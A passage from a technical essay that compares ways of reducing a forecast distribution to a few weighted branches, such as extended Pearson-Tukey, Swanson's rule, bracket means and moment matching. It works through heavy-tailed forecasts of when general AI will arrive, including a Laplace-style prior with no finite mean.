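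If the wait is lognormal, P10, P50 and P90 can give a better estimate of the mean. Bickel and colleagues recommend applying Swanson's weights to the logarithms of the three waits to estimate the mean and variance of the wait's logarithm, which is normally distributed, and then using the lognormal formula to calculate the mean wait. In the example this gives 16.37 years instead of 15.64. The method produces no branches, so it helps only someone who needs the average.

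### Tests on bell-shaped distributions

Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on 78 *beta distributions*, which describe quantities with a lower and an upper limit. Two shape parameters set how lopsided and how concentrated each distribution is. Keefer and Bodily gave each parameter twelve values between 2 and 60 and used every distinct combination, which produced only distributions with a single peak. They knew each distribution's exact mean and variance and gave the rules exact percentiles, so the test measured only the error from replacing the curve with three branches.

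Extended Pearson-Tukey was clearly the most accurate rule. Its error averaged 0.02 percent for the mean and 0.46 percent for the variance, with maximums of 0.07 and 1.6 percent. Swanson's rule was nearly as accurate for the mean, with an average error of 0.05 percent, but its error for the variance averaged 2.7 percent and reached 11.1 percent. The comparison did not include the 25-50-25 rule.

The popular methods that used the mode did much worse. PERT, a standard method for planning projects, estimates the mean by adding the minimum, four times the mode and the maximum, then dividing by six. Its average error for the mean was 42 percent. That formula doesn't work for a forecast with no latest possible date, but a version that replaces the two limits with P5 and P95 does, and its average error was 6 percent on the beta distributions. On the running example, this version gives a mean wait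 of 11.4 years, five years too short, because it gives two thirds of the weight to a mode in 2030. A forecaster's "most likely year" is not a safe substitute for the median in a three-point rule.

Decision trees usually contain more than one uncertainty, so Keefer and Bodily also tested the rules on 216 pairs of related quantities. They estimated the mean and variance of each pair's sum and product from nine combinations of branches. The variance of the product was the hardest to estimate, with an average error of 0.6 percent for extended Pearson-Tukey and 4 percent for Swanson's rule. These results are encouraging for a tree that combines, say, an arrival date with a cost, provided neither is very skewed.

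The ranking changes if we judge the rules by how closely their branches follow the forecast's cumulative distribution. Whatever the shape of the forecast, the largest gap between the branches and that distribution is 31.5 percentage points for extended Pearson-Tukey, 25 for the 25-50-25 rule, and 20 for Swanson's rule. Extended Pearson-Tukey has the largest gap because it puts 63 percent of the probability on a single date, which also helps it estimate the mean of a single-humped distribution.

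The 78 test distributions were also only moderately skewed. Their highest skewness is 1.3, about the same as a lognormal with a sigma of 0.4, while the running example's is 6.18. Keefer and Bodily tried some lognormals and found that the errors grew quickly with sigma. They concluded that it is imprudent to use any three-point rule, even just for the mean and variance, on a distribution that looks highly skewed or sharply peaked, which describes most AI arrival forecasts.

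### Tests on 2,800 shapes

Thirty years later, *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* repeated the comparison on a much wider range of shapes. Hammond and Bickel used the Pearson system, a set of distribution families that covers every possible combination of skewness and *kurtosis*. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are heavy. Hammond and Bickel tested about 2,800 distributions on a grid with squared skewness up to 4 and kurtosis up to 10. They gave each a mean and a standard deviation of 1 so that errors would be comparable.

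Three of the families are most useful here. A waiting time with no latest date has a lower limit but no upper limit, like the *beta prime* family. A forecast conditional on arrival before 2100 has both limits and may look like a bell-shaped beta. The third family, the U-shaped betas, has most of its probability near the two ends. The table gives the average errors. The figures for equal thirds come from Hammond and Bickel (2012), *Online Supplement for Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*.

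| Rule | Beta prime: mean | Beta prime: variance | Bell-shaped beta: mean | Bell-shaped beta: variance | U-shaped beta: mean | U-shaped beta: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quadrature | −0.1% | −2.1% | −0.2% | 0.0% | −8.2% | +15.4% |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | −0.1% | −4.5% | +0.1% | −0.3% | −4.1% | +21.4% |
| Swanson's rule | −0.6% | −16.6% | +0.4% | −5.3% | +15.3% | +30.4% |
| Equal thirds | −0.2% | −16.6% | +0.9% | −4.5% | +20.3% | +29.6% |
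| 25-50-25 rule | −4.2% | −29.8% | −3.0% | −20.4% | +4.0% | +15.5% |

For single-humped distributions, all the rules except 25-50-25 give nearly the same mean, but they differ greatly in how much of the variance they preserve. On beta prime distributions, the two rules with branches near P5 and P95 lose a few percent of the variance, Swanson's rule and equal thirds lose about a sixth, and the 25-50-25 rule loses nearly a third.

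Analysts who like those weights can reduce the error by moving the outer branches. Miller and Rice proposed a very similar rule in 1983, with weights of 24.8, 50.4 and 24.8 percent on P8.5, P50 and P91.5. Hammond and Bickel found that it underestimated the mean of the beta prime shapes by 1.7 percent, instead of 4.2 percent, and the variance by 18.5 percent. On the running example, it gives a mean wait of 15.45 years instead of 14.70.

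The grid is wide by the standards of earlier tests, but AI forecasts still fall well outside it. The running example has a kurtosis of 114 and a squared skewness of 38. A lognormal stays inside the grid only up to a sigma of about 0.53, where its P90 is roughly twice as far away as its median. Every sigma calculated above from a published AI forecast is higher. Hammond and Bickel reached the same conclusions when they extended the grid by half in both directions, but this raises the limit only to about 0.63. Their results are good evidence about which rule is better, but the table can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be on an AI forecast.

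### Forecasts with two humps

*Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* reports that none of these rules performs well over even a quarter of the U-shaped region. Some of their average errors on U-shaped distributions look tolerable only because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The largest error in the mean was 41 percent for extended Pearson-Tukey and 30 percent for the 25-50-25 rule. Hammond and Bickel also advise caution with any distribution that has more than one peak.

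One example is the pooled forecast from the earlier pair of forecasters, with medians of 3 and 30 years. When their probabilities are averaged, the mean wait is 18.7 years. Swanson's rule gives 18.1 years, but extended Pearson-Tukey gives only 16.8, which is 10 percent too low. The usual ranking reverses because extended Pearson-Tukey puts 63 percent of the weight on the pooled median, which falls between the two humps. (It still does better on the variance, which it underestimates by 6 percent against 16 percent for Swanson's rule.)

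Applying the rule to each forecaster separately and halving the weights fixes this. The result has six branches instead of three, but its mean is correct to within a week. It also keeps the disagreement visible, because the heaviest branches are at 3 and 30 years, with 31.5 percent each, and no branch falls in the gap between the two camps.

### Weights tailored to the type of quantity

Hammond and Bickel end *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* with new rules for each family of distributions. They tried every whole-number percentile from P1 to P20 for the early branch, with the matching percentile for the late one, and found the weights that minimized the average squared error in the mean. To choose a rule, an analyst mainly needs to know whether the quantity has limits on both sides, one side or neither.

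For a quantity with a limit on only one side, such as a waiting time, the best rule puts weights of 16.4, 67.2 and 16.4 percent on P4, P50 and P96. Hammond and Bickel recognize that many people will keep using P10 and P90, and the best weights on P10, P50 and P90 are 30.8, 38.4 and 30.8 percent. If the forecast also has an upper limit and is bell-shaped, the best weights on the same three percentiles are 29.6, 40.8 and 29.6 percent. Swanson's rule lies between these two sets, which is a point in its favour.

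They also allowed asymmetric outer branches, such as P7 and P94, and found that the asymmetry barely helped except on U-shaped distributions. It adds little even for skewed quantities because the percentiles already reflect the skew. When a quantity is skewed to the right, for example, P96 is much further from the median than P4 is.

The fitted weights for the two waiting-time rules nearly satisfy the condition from the normal distribution, 2wz² = 1, with values of 1.005 and 1.012. For the best symmetric rule on U-shaped distributions, which uses P15 and P85, the value is only 0.64. A rule based on the normal distribution is therefore close to the best available for ordinary single-peaked distributions but badly wrong for U-shaped ones.

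On the running example, the P4 rule gives a mean wait of 16.45 years, two weeks below the true mean. This is partly luck, because the rule's weights are slightly higher than the condition requires, which offsets the missing tail. The rule also relies on the forecaster's P96, which few forecasters could state to within a decade. The tailored P10 rule gives 15.79 years, which is eight months below the true mean and two months closer than Swanson's rule.

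Changing the weights can't always correct the variance. Hammond and Bickel chose theirs to match the mean, and on beta prime shapes the tailored P10 rule still loses 14.5 percent of the variance. In the running example, no set of weights on P10, P50 and P90 can match both the mean and the variance. If the branches have the correct mean of 16.49 years, their largest possible variance is 268, with no weight on the median, but the true variance is 467.

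Branches at P5, P50 and P95 can match the forecast's mean and variance, but only with weights of about 59, 14 and 27 percent. The branch dated December 2028 then gets 59 percent, although the forecast gives only a 5 percent chance of arrival by that date. Matching both the mean and the variance with weights that readers could take as probabilities requires different dates or more than three branches.

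## Branches computed from the whole distribution

An analyst who has the whole distribution, either as a formula or as thousands of simulated dates, doesn't have to use fixed percentiles. The simplest alternative is to cut the forecast into *brackets*, which are ranges of dates with a known probability, and pick one date from each. Each branch's weight is the probability of its bracket, so readers can take it literally. *Moment matching* instead solves for dates and weights that reproduce the forecast's mean, variance and higher moments.

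### Cutting the forecast into brackets

The *bracket median* and *bracket mean* methods both plot the cumulative distribution with dates along the bottom and probability up the side, then divide the vertical axis into intervals. In the running example, lines at 25 and 75 percent meet the curve at February 2032 and August 2046. The bracket median method represents each interval by the date that splits its probability in half, and the bracket mean method uses the interval's average date.

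A bracket's median needs no calculation because it is the percentile halfway up the bracket. Three equal brackets have their medians at P16.7, P50 and P83.3, which in the example are 3.8, 10 and 26.3 years away (October 2030, January 2037 and April 2053). These are sensible dates for scenarios, but their average is 13.4 years, 19 percent below the true mean of 16.5. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the last bracket, which has a median of 26.3 years and a mean of 35.4.

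Bracket means reproduce the overall mean exactly, since the average of the brackets' averages, weighted by probability, is the average of everything. For the running example, the mean wait in a bracket that runs from a to b on the bell curve is

$$16.49 \times \frac{\Phi(b-1)-\Phi(a-1)}{\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)},$$

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z and the 1 being subtracted is sigma. With 25-50-25 intervals, the branches fall at 3.1, 10.7 and 41.4 years, or February 2030, September 2037 and May 2068. If the forecast is a list of simulated dates, the analyst can sort the list, cut it at the same percentages and average each piece.

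The method can also be carried out on a graph, which is why it is more commonly called *equal areas*. Within each horizontal strip of the graph, the analyst moves a vertical line left or right until the area between the line and the curve is the same on both sides. The line then marks the bracket mean, because height on the graph is probability and width is years, and equal areas mean that the early and late departures from the line cancel. Bickel and colleagues report that people are good at finding these points by eye.

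This is harder for AI forecasts because the top strip has no right-hand edge. If the analyst ends the graph in 2100 and treats all later arrivals as if they happened that year, the late branch of the example falls from 41.4 to 37.6 years, although only 2.3 percent of the probability lies after 2100.

The choice between medians and means hardly matters on a normal distribution. With 25-50-25 intervals, medians put the outer branches at P12.5 and P87.5, close to the bracket means behind the 25-50-25 rule. The choice can matter a lot on a real AI forecast: if a lognormal describes the later half of the late-October Metaculus forecast for general AI, the latest quarter has its median in 2045 and its mean in 2056. Metaculus's published quartiles don't show how probability is spread within that quarter, so both dates depend on the fitted tail, especially the mean.

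### The spread that bracket means lose

Every bracket mean replaces a range of dates with one date, so the variation inside the bracket disappears. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{variance of } T = \text{variance of the branch dates} + \text{average variance within the brackets}.$$

For the three bracket means above, this is 467 = 216 + 251, so the branches keep 46 percent of the variance.

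The second part is never negative, so bracket means never overstate the variance, and they understate it whenever a bracket contains more than one possible date. Miller and Rice proved more generally in *Discrete Approximations of Probability Distributions* (1983) that the method understates every even moment. This is because even powers curve upwards, so the average of the squares, for example, exceeds the square of the average. For a quantity that can't be negative, such as a wait, the method also understates every odd moment higher than the first, which is the mean.

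Hammond and Bickel measured these losses on their 2,800 test shapes. They used equal brackets, except when taking three bracket means, where they split the brackets 25-50-25. The table gives the average errors for the same families of distributions.

| Method | Beta prime: mean | Beta prime: variance | Bell-shaped beta: mean | Bell-shaped beta: variance | U-shaped beta: mean | U-shaped beta: variance |
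|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bracket medians | −8.7% | −50.4% | −6.8% | −40.4% | −2.0% | −28.8% |
| Five bracket medians | −5.5% | −35.7% | −4.0% | −26.0% | +0.4% | −0.7% |
| Three bracket means | 0 | −27.1% | 0 | −22.2% | 0 | −20.7% |
| Five bracket means | 0 | −18.5% | 0 | −13.0% | 0 | −10.3% |

Bracket medians do badly here, and Hammond and Bickel advise against them for anyone who wants accurate moments. Five bracket medians score well on U-shaped distributions only because large errors in both directions, up to 37 percent for the variance, average out. More surprisingly, bracket means, which use the whole curve, also lose far more variance than extended Pearson-Tukey, which was only 4.5 percent short on the beta prime shapes. Extended Pearson-Tukey does better even though it ignores the shape of the curve, because its outer branches are further out.

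Bickel and colleagues valued an oil field whose size was lognormal with a sigma of 1, so their percentage errors apply directly to the running example. Three bracket means lost 54 percent of the variance, and four, with intervals of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent, lost 37 percent. Extended Pearson-Tukey lost 36 percent with three branches.

The errors of bracket means depend much less on the shape of the distribution. Hammond and Bickel therefore recommend them for forecasts with more than one hump, where three-point rules are unreliable. This is good advice for the mean, but a careless choice of intervals can still put a branch at an unlikely date. In the earlier pooled forecast, one forecaster has a median of 3 years and the other a median of 30. With 25-50-25 intervals, the branches fall at 2.1, 12.8 and 47.0 years. The middle branch carries half of the weight but falls in the gap between the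 two humps, because its bracket combines the later half of the first forecaster's dates with the earlier half of the second's.

Adding a cut at the pooled median, which lies in the gap, fixes this. The four branches are then at 2.1, 4.7, 21.0 and 47.0 years, each with a probability of 25 percent, and each branch belongs to one camp. The analyst should put a boundary in any gap in a forecast.

### Matching the moments exactly

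A set of n branches has n dates and n weights. The weights must add up to 1, which leaves 2n − 1 numbers free to match the forecast's moments. Gauss worked out how to do this in the nineteenth century while looking for ways to approximate integrals. Two branches can match the mean, variance and skewness, and three can match the first five moments. The weights are always positive, provided the forecast's moments are finite. Hammond and Bickel call the method the "gold standard" because an analyst can match as many moments as desired by adding branches.

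The two-branch case takes only a few lines. Let x be a date measured in standard deviations from the mean, and let s be the skewness. The two branch dates are the solutions of

$$x^2 = 1 + s\,x.$$

Averaging both sides over the two branches gives a variance of 1, as required, because the average of x is zero. Multiplying both sides by x before averaging shows that the average of x cubed is s.

The running example has a skewness of 6.18, so the solutions are −0.158 and 6.34. The weights have to balance around the mean, which gives the late branch 0.158/(0.158 + 6.34), or 2.4 percent. With a mean of 16.5 years and a standard deviation of 21.6, the result is

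- 13 years (early 2040), with a weight of 97.6 percent
- 154 years (2180), with a weight of 2.4 percent.

These two branches match the forecast's mean, variance and skewness exactly, but they are useless as a pair of scenarios. The forecast gives a 61 percent chance that AI arrives before the earlier date, and the later date is in the late twenty-second century.

Adding a third branch makes the result worse. The branches then fall 12, 122 and 1,219 years away, and the last, in the year 3246, has a weight of about one in 100,000.

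The arithmetic is correct, but the branches depend heavily on the far tail. Half of the example's mean comes from waits longer than 27 years, which have a 16 percent probability. Half of the average squared wait comes from waits longer than 74 years, which have a 2.3 percent probability. Half of the average cubed wait comes from waits longer than 201 years, which have a probability of about one in 740. The branches therefore depend on whether the chance of arrival after 2228 is one in 740 or one in 400, a difference about which no forecaster has a considered opinion.

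Reilly (2002) pointed out that, in practice, analysts have to estimate the moments from a curve fitted to a few judgements. In some of Reilly's examples, the higher moments were wrong by more than 100 percent even though the fitted curve was never more than one percentage point from the true one.

Moving the latest one percent of the example's probability, everything after mid-2129, to mid-2129 produces the same effect. This changes the cumulative curve by at most one percentage point, a difference too small to detect by interviewing the forecaster. But the two matched branches move from 13 and 154 years to 9.9 and 67 years, and the weight on the late one rises from 2.4 to 10.6 percent.

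A better option for a lognormal is to match the moments of the logarithm, as Bickel and colleagues recommend. The logarithm follows a bell curve, so the two branches are one standard deviation either side of its centre, at 50 percent each. In the example these are 3.7 and 27.2 years (September 2030 and March 2054). Their mean is 6 percent too low and they keep only 30 percent of the variance, but it is easy to write scenarios for those dates. The three-branch version is the normal quadrature rule, which came closest of the fixed rules to the example's mean.

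Bickel and colleagues also calculated four-branch sets for several lognormals, for use when the mean and variance of the wait itself are needed. The set for a sigma of 1 uses P10, the mode, the median and P95, and matches both the mean and the variance. However, it puts 71 percent of the weight on the first two dates, October 2029 and September 2030, while the forecast gives only a 16 percent chance of arrival by September 2030. Such a set is therefore fine for spreadsheet calculations as long as the weights aren't published.

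A gentler approach is to adjust branches that already look reasonable. In *Discretizing Distributions with Exact Moments*, Tanaka and Toda (2015) look for the discrete distribution that matches the chosen moments and stays as close as possible to the initial branches. They measure closeness by *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Applied to the extended Pearson-Tukey branches of the running example, with only the mean to match, this changes the weights from 18.5, 63 and 18.5 percent to 18.3, 62.7 and 19.0. The mean is then exact, and the change is too small for a reader to notice. Matching the variance too would bring back the distorted weights found earlier for those three dates, because only one set of three weights can match both the mean and the variance and add up to 1.

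### Staying close to the whole curve

A planner may care more about how closely the branches follow the whole forecast than about how well they match its moments. Keefer and Bodily found that with five bracket medians, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the branches and the forecast is 10 percentage points, half as much as with Swanson's rule. Yet on their 78 beta distributions, the five bracket medians lost 21.5 percent of the variance on average, far more than the three-point rules did.

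The economist Kennan (2006), in *A Note on Discrete Approximations of Continuous Distributions*, worked out which branches are closest. Let F be the forecast's cumulative distribution and G that of the branches. Kennan defines the distance between them as

$$\left(\int \lvert G(x)-F(x)\rvert^{p}\,dF(x)\right)^{1/p}$$

for any positive p. In words, pick a date at random from the forecast, look at the gap between the two curves on that date, raise it to the power p, average over all dates and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the average gap, and as p grows it approaches the largest gap.

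For any value of p, the best n branches have equal weights and sit at the percentiles (2i − 1)/(2n), for i from 1 to n. These are the medians of n equally probable brackets. The average gap is 1/(4n) and the largest is 1/(2n), or 8.3 and 16.7 percentage points for three branches. For two branches, the best percentiles are P25 and P75. Metaculus publishes these quartiles, and giving each a weight of 50 percent produces the closest possible pair.

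The result depends on the dF in the integral, which weights each gap by the forecast's probability, not by how many years the gap lasts. In the running example, the last of three equal branches is in April 2053. From then on the branches' curve is at 100 percent, while the forecast's is still at 83 percent and takes decades to approach 100. By Kennan's measure this long gap counts for only a sixth of the total, because only a sixth of the probability lies there. Measured in years, it is very large. The mean wait equals the area above the cumulative curve, so the 3.1 years missing from the branches' mean are the net area between the two curves. Equal weights are therefore optimal for someone who cares about percentiles and cumulative probabilities, but not for someone who cares about average dates.

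Kennan also shows how to choose weights when the dates are already fixed. Between one branch and the next, the branches' curve should be halfway between their two percentiles. With P10, P50 and P90, it should be at 30 percent between the first two branches and 70 percent between the last two, so the weights are 30, 40 and 30 percent, which is Swanson's rule. The weights that follow the forecast's curve most closely also preserve a normal distribution's variance at only one pair of outer percentiles, which is very close to P10 and P90. At P5 and P95, the closest weights would be 27.5, 45 and 27.5 percent, and they would overstate the example's mean by 17 percent.

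The table compares several sets of branches on the running example.

| Branches | Waits in years (weights) | Error in mean | Variance kept | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal bracket medians | 3.8, 10, 26.3 (33% each) | −19% | 19% | 17 |
| Swanson's rule | 2.8, 10, 36.0 (30%, 40%, 30%) | −5% | 40% | 20 |
| Three bracket means | 3.1, 10.7, 41.4 (25%, 50%, 25%) | 0 | 46% | 28 |
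| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 1.9, 10, 51.8 (18.5%, 63%, 18.5%) | −1.5% | 63% | 31.5 |
| Two-branch moment matching | 13.1, 153.6 (97.6%, 2.4%) | 0 | 100% | 61 |

Methods that match the forecast's variance more closely fit its curve less well. Bracket means seem the best compromise for a set of scenarios with probabilities attached, since they preserve the forecast's average and each weight is the probability of its bracket. For a calculation whose branches won't be presented as scenarios, extended Pearson-Tukey keeps more of the spread.

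With more branches, a set can combine some properties of bracket means and moment matching. Luceño (1999), in *Discrete approximations to continuous univariate distributions*, analyses sets of M × N branches that share the forecast's moments up to order 2N − 1 and whose cumulative curve meets the forecast's in at least M + 1 places. Bracket means have these properties with N = 1, and pure moment matching has them with M = 1. Sets with both M and N above 1 could be useful for a computer model, but even two brackets with two branches each would match the forecast's skewness, so the latest branch would again depend on a tail that nobody can forecast.

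### How many branches

Hammond and Bickel note that most discretizations have three branches and that five is not uncommon. Adding branches always improves the bracket methods, but slowly. The next table shows the results for equal brackets on the running example.

| Number of branches | Bracket medians: largest gap (percentage points) | Bracket medians: error in mean | Bracket medians: variance kept | Bracket means: variance kept |
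|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | −25% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 16.7 | −19% | 19% | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | −13% | 30% | 53% |
| 10 | 5 | −8% | 44% | 67% |

Even with ten branches, the bracket-median method understates the mean by 8 percent, a larger error than Swanson's rule gives with three. Brackets of equal probability put most of the branches before 2050, where the forecast is already well represented.

Extra branches are most useful where the distribution is most spread out. With three bracket means and 25-50-25 intervals, 97 percent of the lost variance is inside the latest quarter, so cutting the middle half into smaller pieces would recover almost nothing. Cutting the latest quarter at P95 replaces the 2068 branch with one in 2057 (20 percent) and one in 2112 (5 percent), and raises the variance kept from 46 to 72 percent. These four branches keep more variance than ten equal ones. Three bracket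 means need unusual weights to match that. The best possible cuts keep 74 percent, but they put the branches 9.5, 42 and 132 years away, with weights of about 83, 16 and 1.5 percent.

A branch in 2112 helps a calculation that depends on very late dates, but it would waste a scenario writer's time. Someone writing for readers who will act in the next ten years would do better to use a fourth branch to split the early part of the forecast, even though this hardly changes the variance.

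The limiting case of more branches is Monte Carlo simulation, in which every random draw is a branch with a tiny weight. For the mean, the numbers of draws given earlier from Bickel and colleagues follow from a simple calculation. Extended Pearson-Tukey misses the example's mean by 0.247 years. The average of N draws has a standard error of 21.6/√N years, and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth 95 percent of the time, so

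$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 21.6}{0.247}\right)^2 \approx 29{,}500.$$

Bracket means give the mean wait exactly, so no number of simulation draws would estimate it better. But a few branches estimate the mean better than they estimate other quantities. For the average squared wait, a simulation becomes more accurate than extended Pearson-Tukey after 2,781 draws and more accurate than Swanson's rule after 941.

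For the average cubed wait, the required number of draws rises again, to 48,591 for extended Pearson-Tukey and 34,475 for Swanson's rule. Yet extended Pearson-Tukey understates this average by 71 percent and Swanson's rule by 84 percent. Simulation needs tens of thousands of draws to beat even these poor estimates reliably, because half of the average comes from waits of more than 201 years, and a thousand draws will contain only one or two of them. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that a high number can mean either that the rule is accurate or that the quantity is hard to simulate, so an analyst should check the rule's error before relying on the comparison.

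## Heavy tails and the chance of no arrival

The errors reported so far for the running example depend on its sigma of 1, and several published AI forecasts have a higher sigma. Keefer and Bodily calculated the errors of two of the three-point rules on fifteen lognormals, with sigmas from 0.1 to 1.5. The table shows five of these lognormals. The second column gives the time to P90 divided by the time to the median, which is easy to check for a published forecast.

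| Sigma | P90 ÷ median | Extended Pearson-Tukey: mean | Swanson's rule: mean | Extended Pearson-Tukey: variance | Swanson's rule: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.07% | −0.5% | −6% | −20% |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | −0.3% | −1.5% | −15% | −35% |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | −1.5% | −5.1% | −37% | −60% |
| 1.2 | 4.7 | −3.3% | −9.4% | −54% | −75% |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | −8.2% | −19% | −77% | −90% |

Tripling sigma from 0.5 to 1.5 makes extended Pearson-Tukey's error in the mean more than a hundred times larger. The error grows because no branch lies beyond P95, and the waits beyond that point make up more of the mean as sigma rises. The longest 5 percent of waits account for 13 percent of the mean at a sigma of 0.5, 26 percent at 1, and 44 percent at 1.5. At 1.5 they also account for 91 percent of the average squared wait.

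The expert panel's forecast is close to the middle row, and the Metaculus forecast for general AI is nearer the bottom row. The errors are percentages, so they matter less when the median wait is short. With a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1.5, the mean wait is 12.3 years, which extended Pearson-Tukey underestimates by one year and Swanson's rule by 2.3 years. A planner could accept either error. Losing 77 or 90 percent of the variance is harder to accept, because anyone who calculates a spread from the branches will think the forecaster is far more certain than the full forecast implies.

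Extended Pearson-Tukey beats Swanson's rule on every lognormal that Keefer and Bodily tried, and Hammond and Bickel found the same ranking. Hammond and Bickel's grid doesn't include the lognormal, but they argue that its beta prime shapes are similar. That is reasonable up to the edge of the grid, at a sigma of about 0.53, where extended Pearson-Tukey loses only 7 percent of the variance, but at a sigma of 1 it loses five times as much.

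### The dispute over Swanson's rule

Oil companies have argued about these errors for decades, since they usually assume that oil field sizes are lognormal. R. E. Megill, who first published Swanson's rule, found that it understated the mean by about 10 percent for a typical drilling prospect and by 45 percent for field sizes across a whole basin. Errors that large occur at sigmas of about 1.2 and 2.1, which in an arrival forecast would put P90 roughly 5 and 14 times as far away as the median. In Toby Ord's forecast, P90 is about 8 times as far away as the median.

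Bickel and colleagues extended Megill's calculation to the variance. The rule misses about 80 percent of the variance for the typical prospect and practically all of it for the basin. They conclude that using the rule directly on lognormal quantities to estimate their moments should count as "an unacceptable professional practice".

Megill had defended the bias as a kind of protection, because a company that underestimates its reserves is less likely to overpay for them. Bickel and colleagues reply that decision makers should get unbiased estimates. In the case of AI, a mean date that is too early might leave a planner better prepared, but the size of this safety margin depends on sigma, and nobody chose it. If two forecasters had the same median, the one who was less sure of the date would have their mean moved earlier by more.

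The geologist Peter Rose offered a better defence of Swanson's rule in 2001. He argued that fields in the largest one percent of a fitted lognormal turn up much less than one percent of the time, so analysts should cut the distribution off there. This removes much of the tail that the rule misses, and in Rose's example the rule then understates the mean by only 1.5 percent. Bickel and colleagues answer that it still understates the variance by 59 percent, and that on another, more skewed truncated lognormal it misses the mean by 10 percent and the variance by 77 percent.

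Rose seems to be right about the mean for some prospects. *A Lot to the Project* (Rose 2003) describes one that, in the numbering used here, has a P10 of 0.15 million barrels, a median of 1 million and a P90 of 7 million, which gives a sigma of 1.5. Swanson's rule puts the mean at about 2.5 million barrels. The full lognormal has a mean of 3.1 million, but cutting off the top and bottom one percent lowers it to 2.5 million.

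The agreement depends on sigma, though. If we cut off only the latest one percent, Swanson's rule is 3.5 percent too high at a sigma of 1, about 1 percent too high at 1.5 and 8 percent too low at 2. The rule and the truncation each leave out part of the tail, and the two omissions happen to be about the same size at a sigma of around 1.5.

In the running example, arrival dates after mid-2129 have a total probability of one percent. Discarding them lowers the mean wait from 16.5 to 15.1 years and the variance from 467 to 240, so they account for almost half of the variance. Swanson's rule loses 60 percent of the variance if we include these dates and 22 percent if we leave them out.

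Rose's reason for discarding the tail doesn't carry over to AI. His claim was about how often very large fields occur, which drilling records can test. There is no record of past AI arrivals, and the little evidence that exists weighs against discarding the tail. Metaculus users once put about twice as much probability after 2199 as a lognormal fitted to their other answers would.

### A forecast with no mean

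Some forecasts have such a heavy tail that the mean doesn't exist. Tom Davidson starts from one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they know little more than how long people have been trying to build it.

Its starting point is a puzzle from the mathematician Laplace. Suppose you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The answer is then

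$$\frac{N+1}{N+2}.$$

Davidson replaces days with years of AI research and sunrises with failures to build AGI. Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by the start of 2020. The chance that the next year would also fail was 65/66, the chance for the year after that was 66/67, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and sixteen years of further failure have a probability of 65/81, or 80 percent. That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson's printed product has one fraction too many and comes to 65/82, which also rounds to 80 percent.)

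At the start of 2027, about 70 years have passed since the workshop. The chance of no arrival within another t years is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{71}{71+t}.$$

The median is 71 years. P5 is 3.7 years away, P10 is 7.9, P90 is 639 and P95 is 1,349. Extended Pearson-Tukey estimates the mean wait as

$$0.185 \times 3.7 + 0.630 \times 71 + 0.185 \times 1{,}349 \approx 295 \text{ years.}$$

Swanson's rule gives 222 years. Both look like ordinary answers, but there is no mean for them to approximate. The mean wait is the area under the no-arrival curve, and the area up to year H is

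$$71 \times \ln\left(1 + \frac{H}{71}\right),$$

which keeps growing as H does. It is 193 years if we stop after a thousand years and 352 if we stop after ten thousand, and every further factor of ten adds another 163. The yearly chance of success might be one in a thousand or one in a million, and the tiny possible values bring such long waits with them that the average never settles.

The infinite mean causes problems for other methods too. The bracket mean method can't assign a date to its last bracket, and moment matching has no finite moments to match. A Monte Carlo simulation does produce an average, but taking ten times as many draws typically raises it by about 163 years. Bracket medians still work because the percentiles are finite. With three equally likely brackets, they put the branches 14, 71 and 355 years away.

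The usual checks on a published forecast would not detect the problem. In this forecast, sigma is 1.71 on both sides of the median when calculated from P10, P50 and P90, and 1.63 on both sides when calculated from the quartiles. An analyst would reasonably fit a lognormal with a sigma of 1.7 and calculate a mean of about 300 years. The lognormal is close to the real curve wherever a forecaster is likely to have an opinion, but the two differ in the far tail enough to change whether the mean is finite.

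This distribution's shape is not unusual. It belongs to the beta prime family, and in Hammond and Bickel's tests on that family, extended Pearson-Tukey estimated the mean with an average error of 0.1 percent. But they tested only members with modest skewness and kurtosis. Both measures are calculated from the mean, and this distribution has no finite mean, so neither is defined for it.

Whether a heavy-tailed distribution has a finite mean, variance or skewness depends on how fast its tail falls. In a *Pareto* tail, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually falls in proportion to a power of 1/t. If the chance falls as 1/t, as it does here, there is no finite mean. If it falls faster than 1/t but no faster than 1/t², the mean is finite but the variance is not. The skewness is finite only if the chance falls faster than 1/t³. *Swanson's rule of thumb*, a post on John D. Cook's website,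 tests the rule on Pareto distributions but uses only powers between 3.1 and 4, so that the skewness exists. According to the post, people often use the Pareto when the skewness is very large or infinite, so this test leaves out many of the cases that matter.

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for AI because it implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year, which is absurd. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Starting from 1 in 300 and keeping the rest of Laplace's method lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 4 percent. The forecast still has no mean, because the change only replaces the 71 in the formula with 369, which stretches the curve over a longer period without changing its shape. Even so, extended Pearson-Tukey would put the mean at about 1,530 years.

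He also tries measuring attempts to build AGI by growth in researcher-years or computing power instead of by calendar years. In his central cases, the probability of AGI by 2036 then rises to 8 or 15 percent. If growth is steady, however, each year brings the same number of attempts, so the tail still falls as 1/t.

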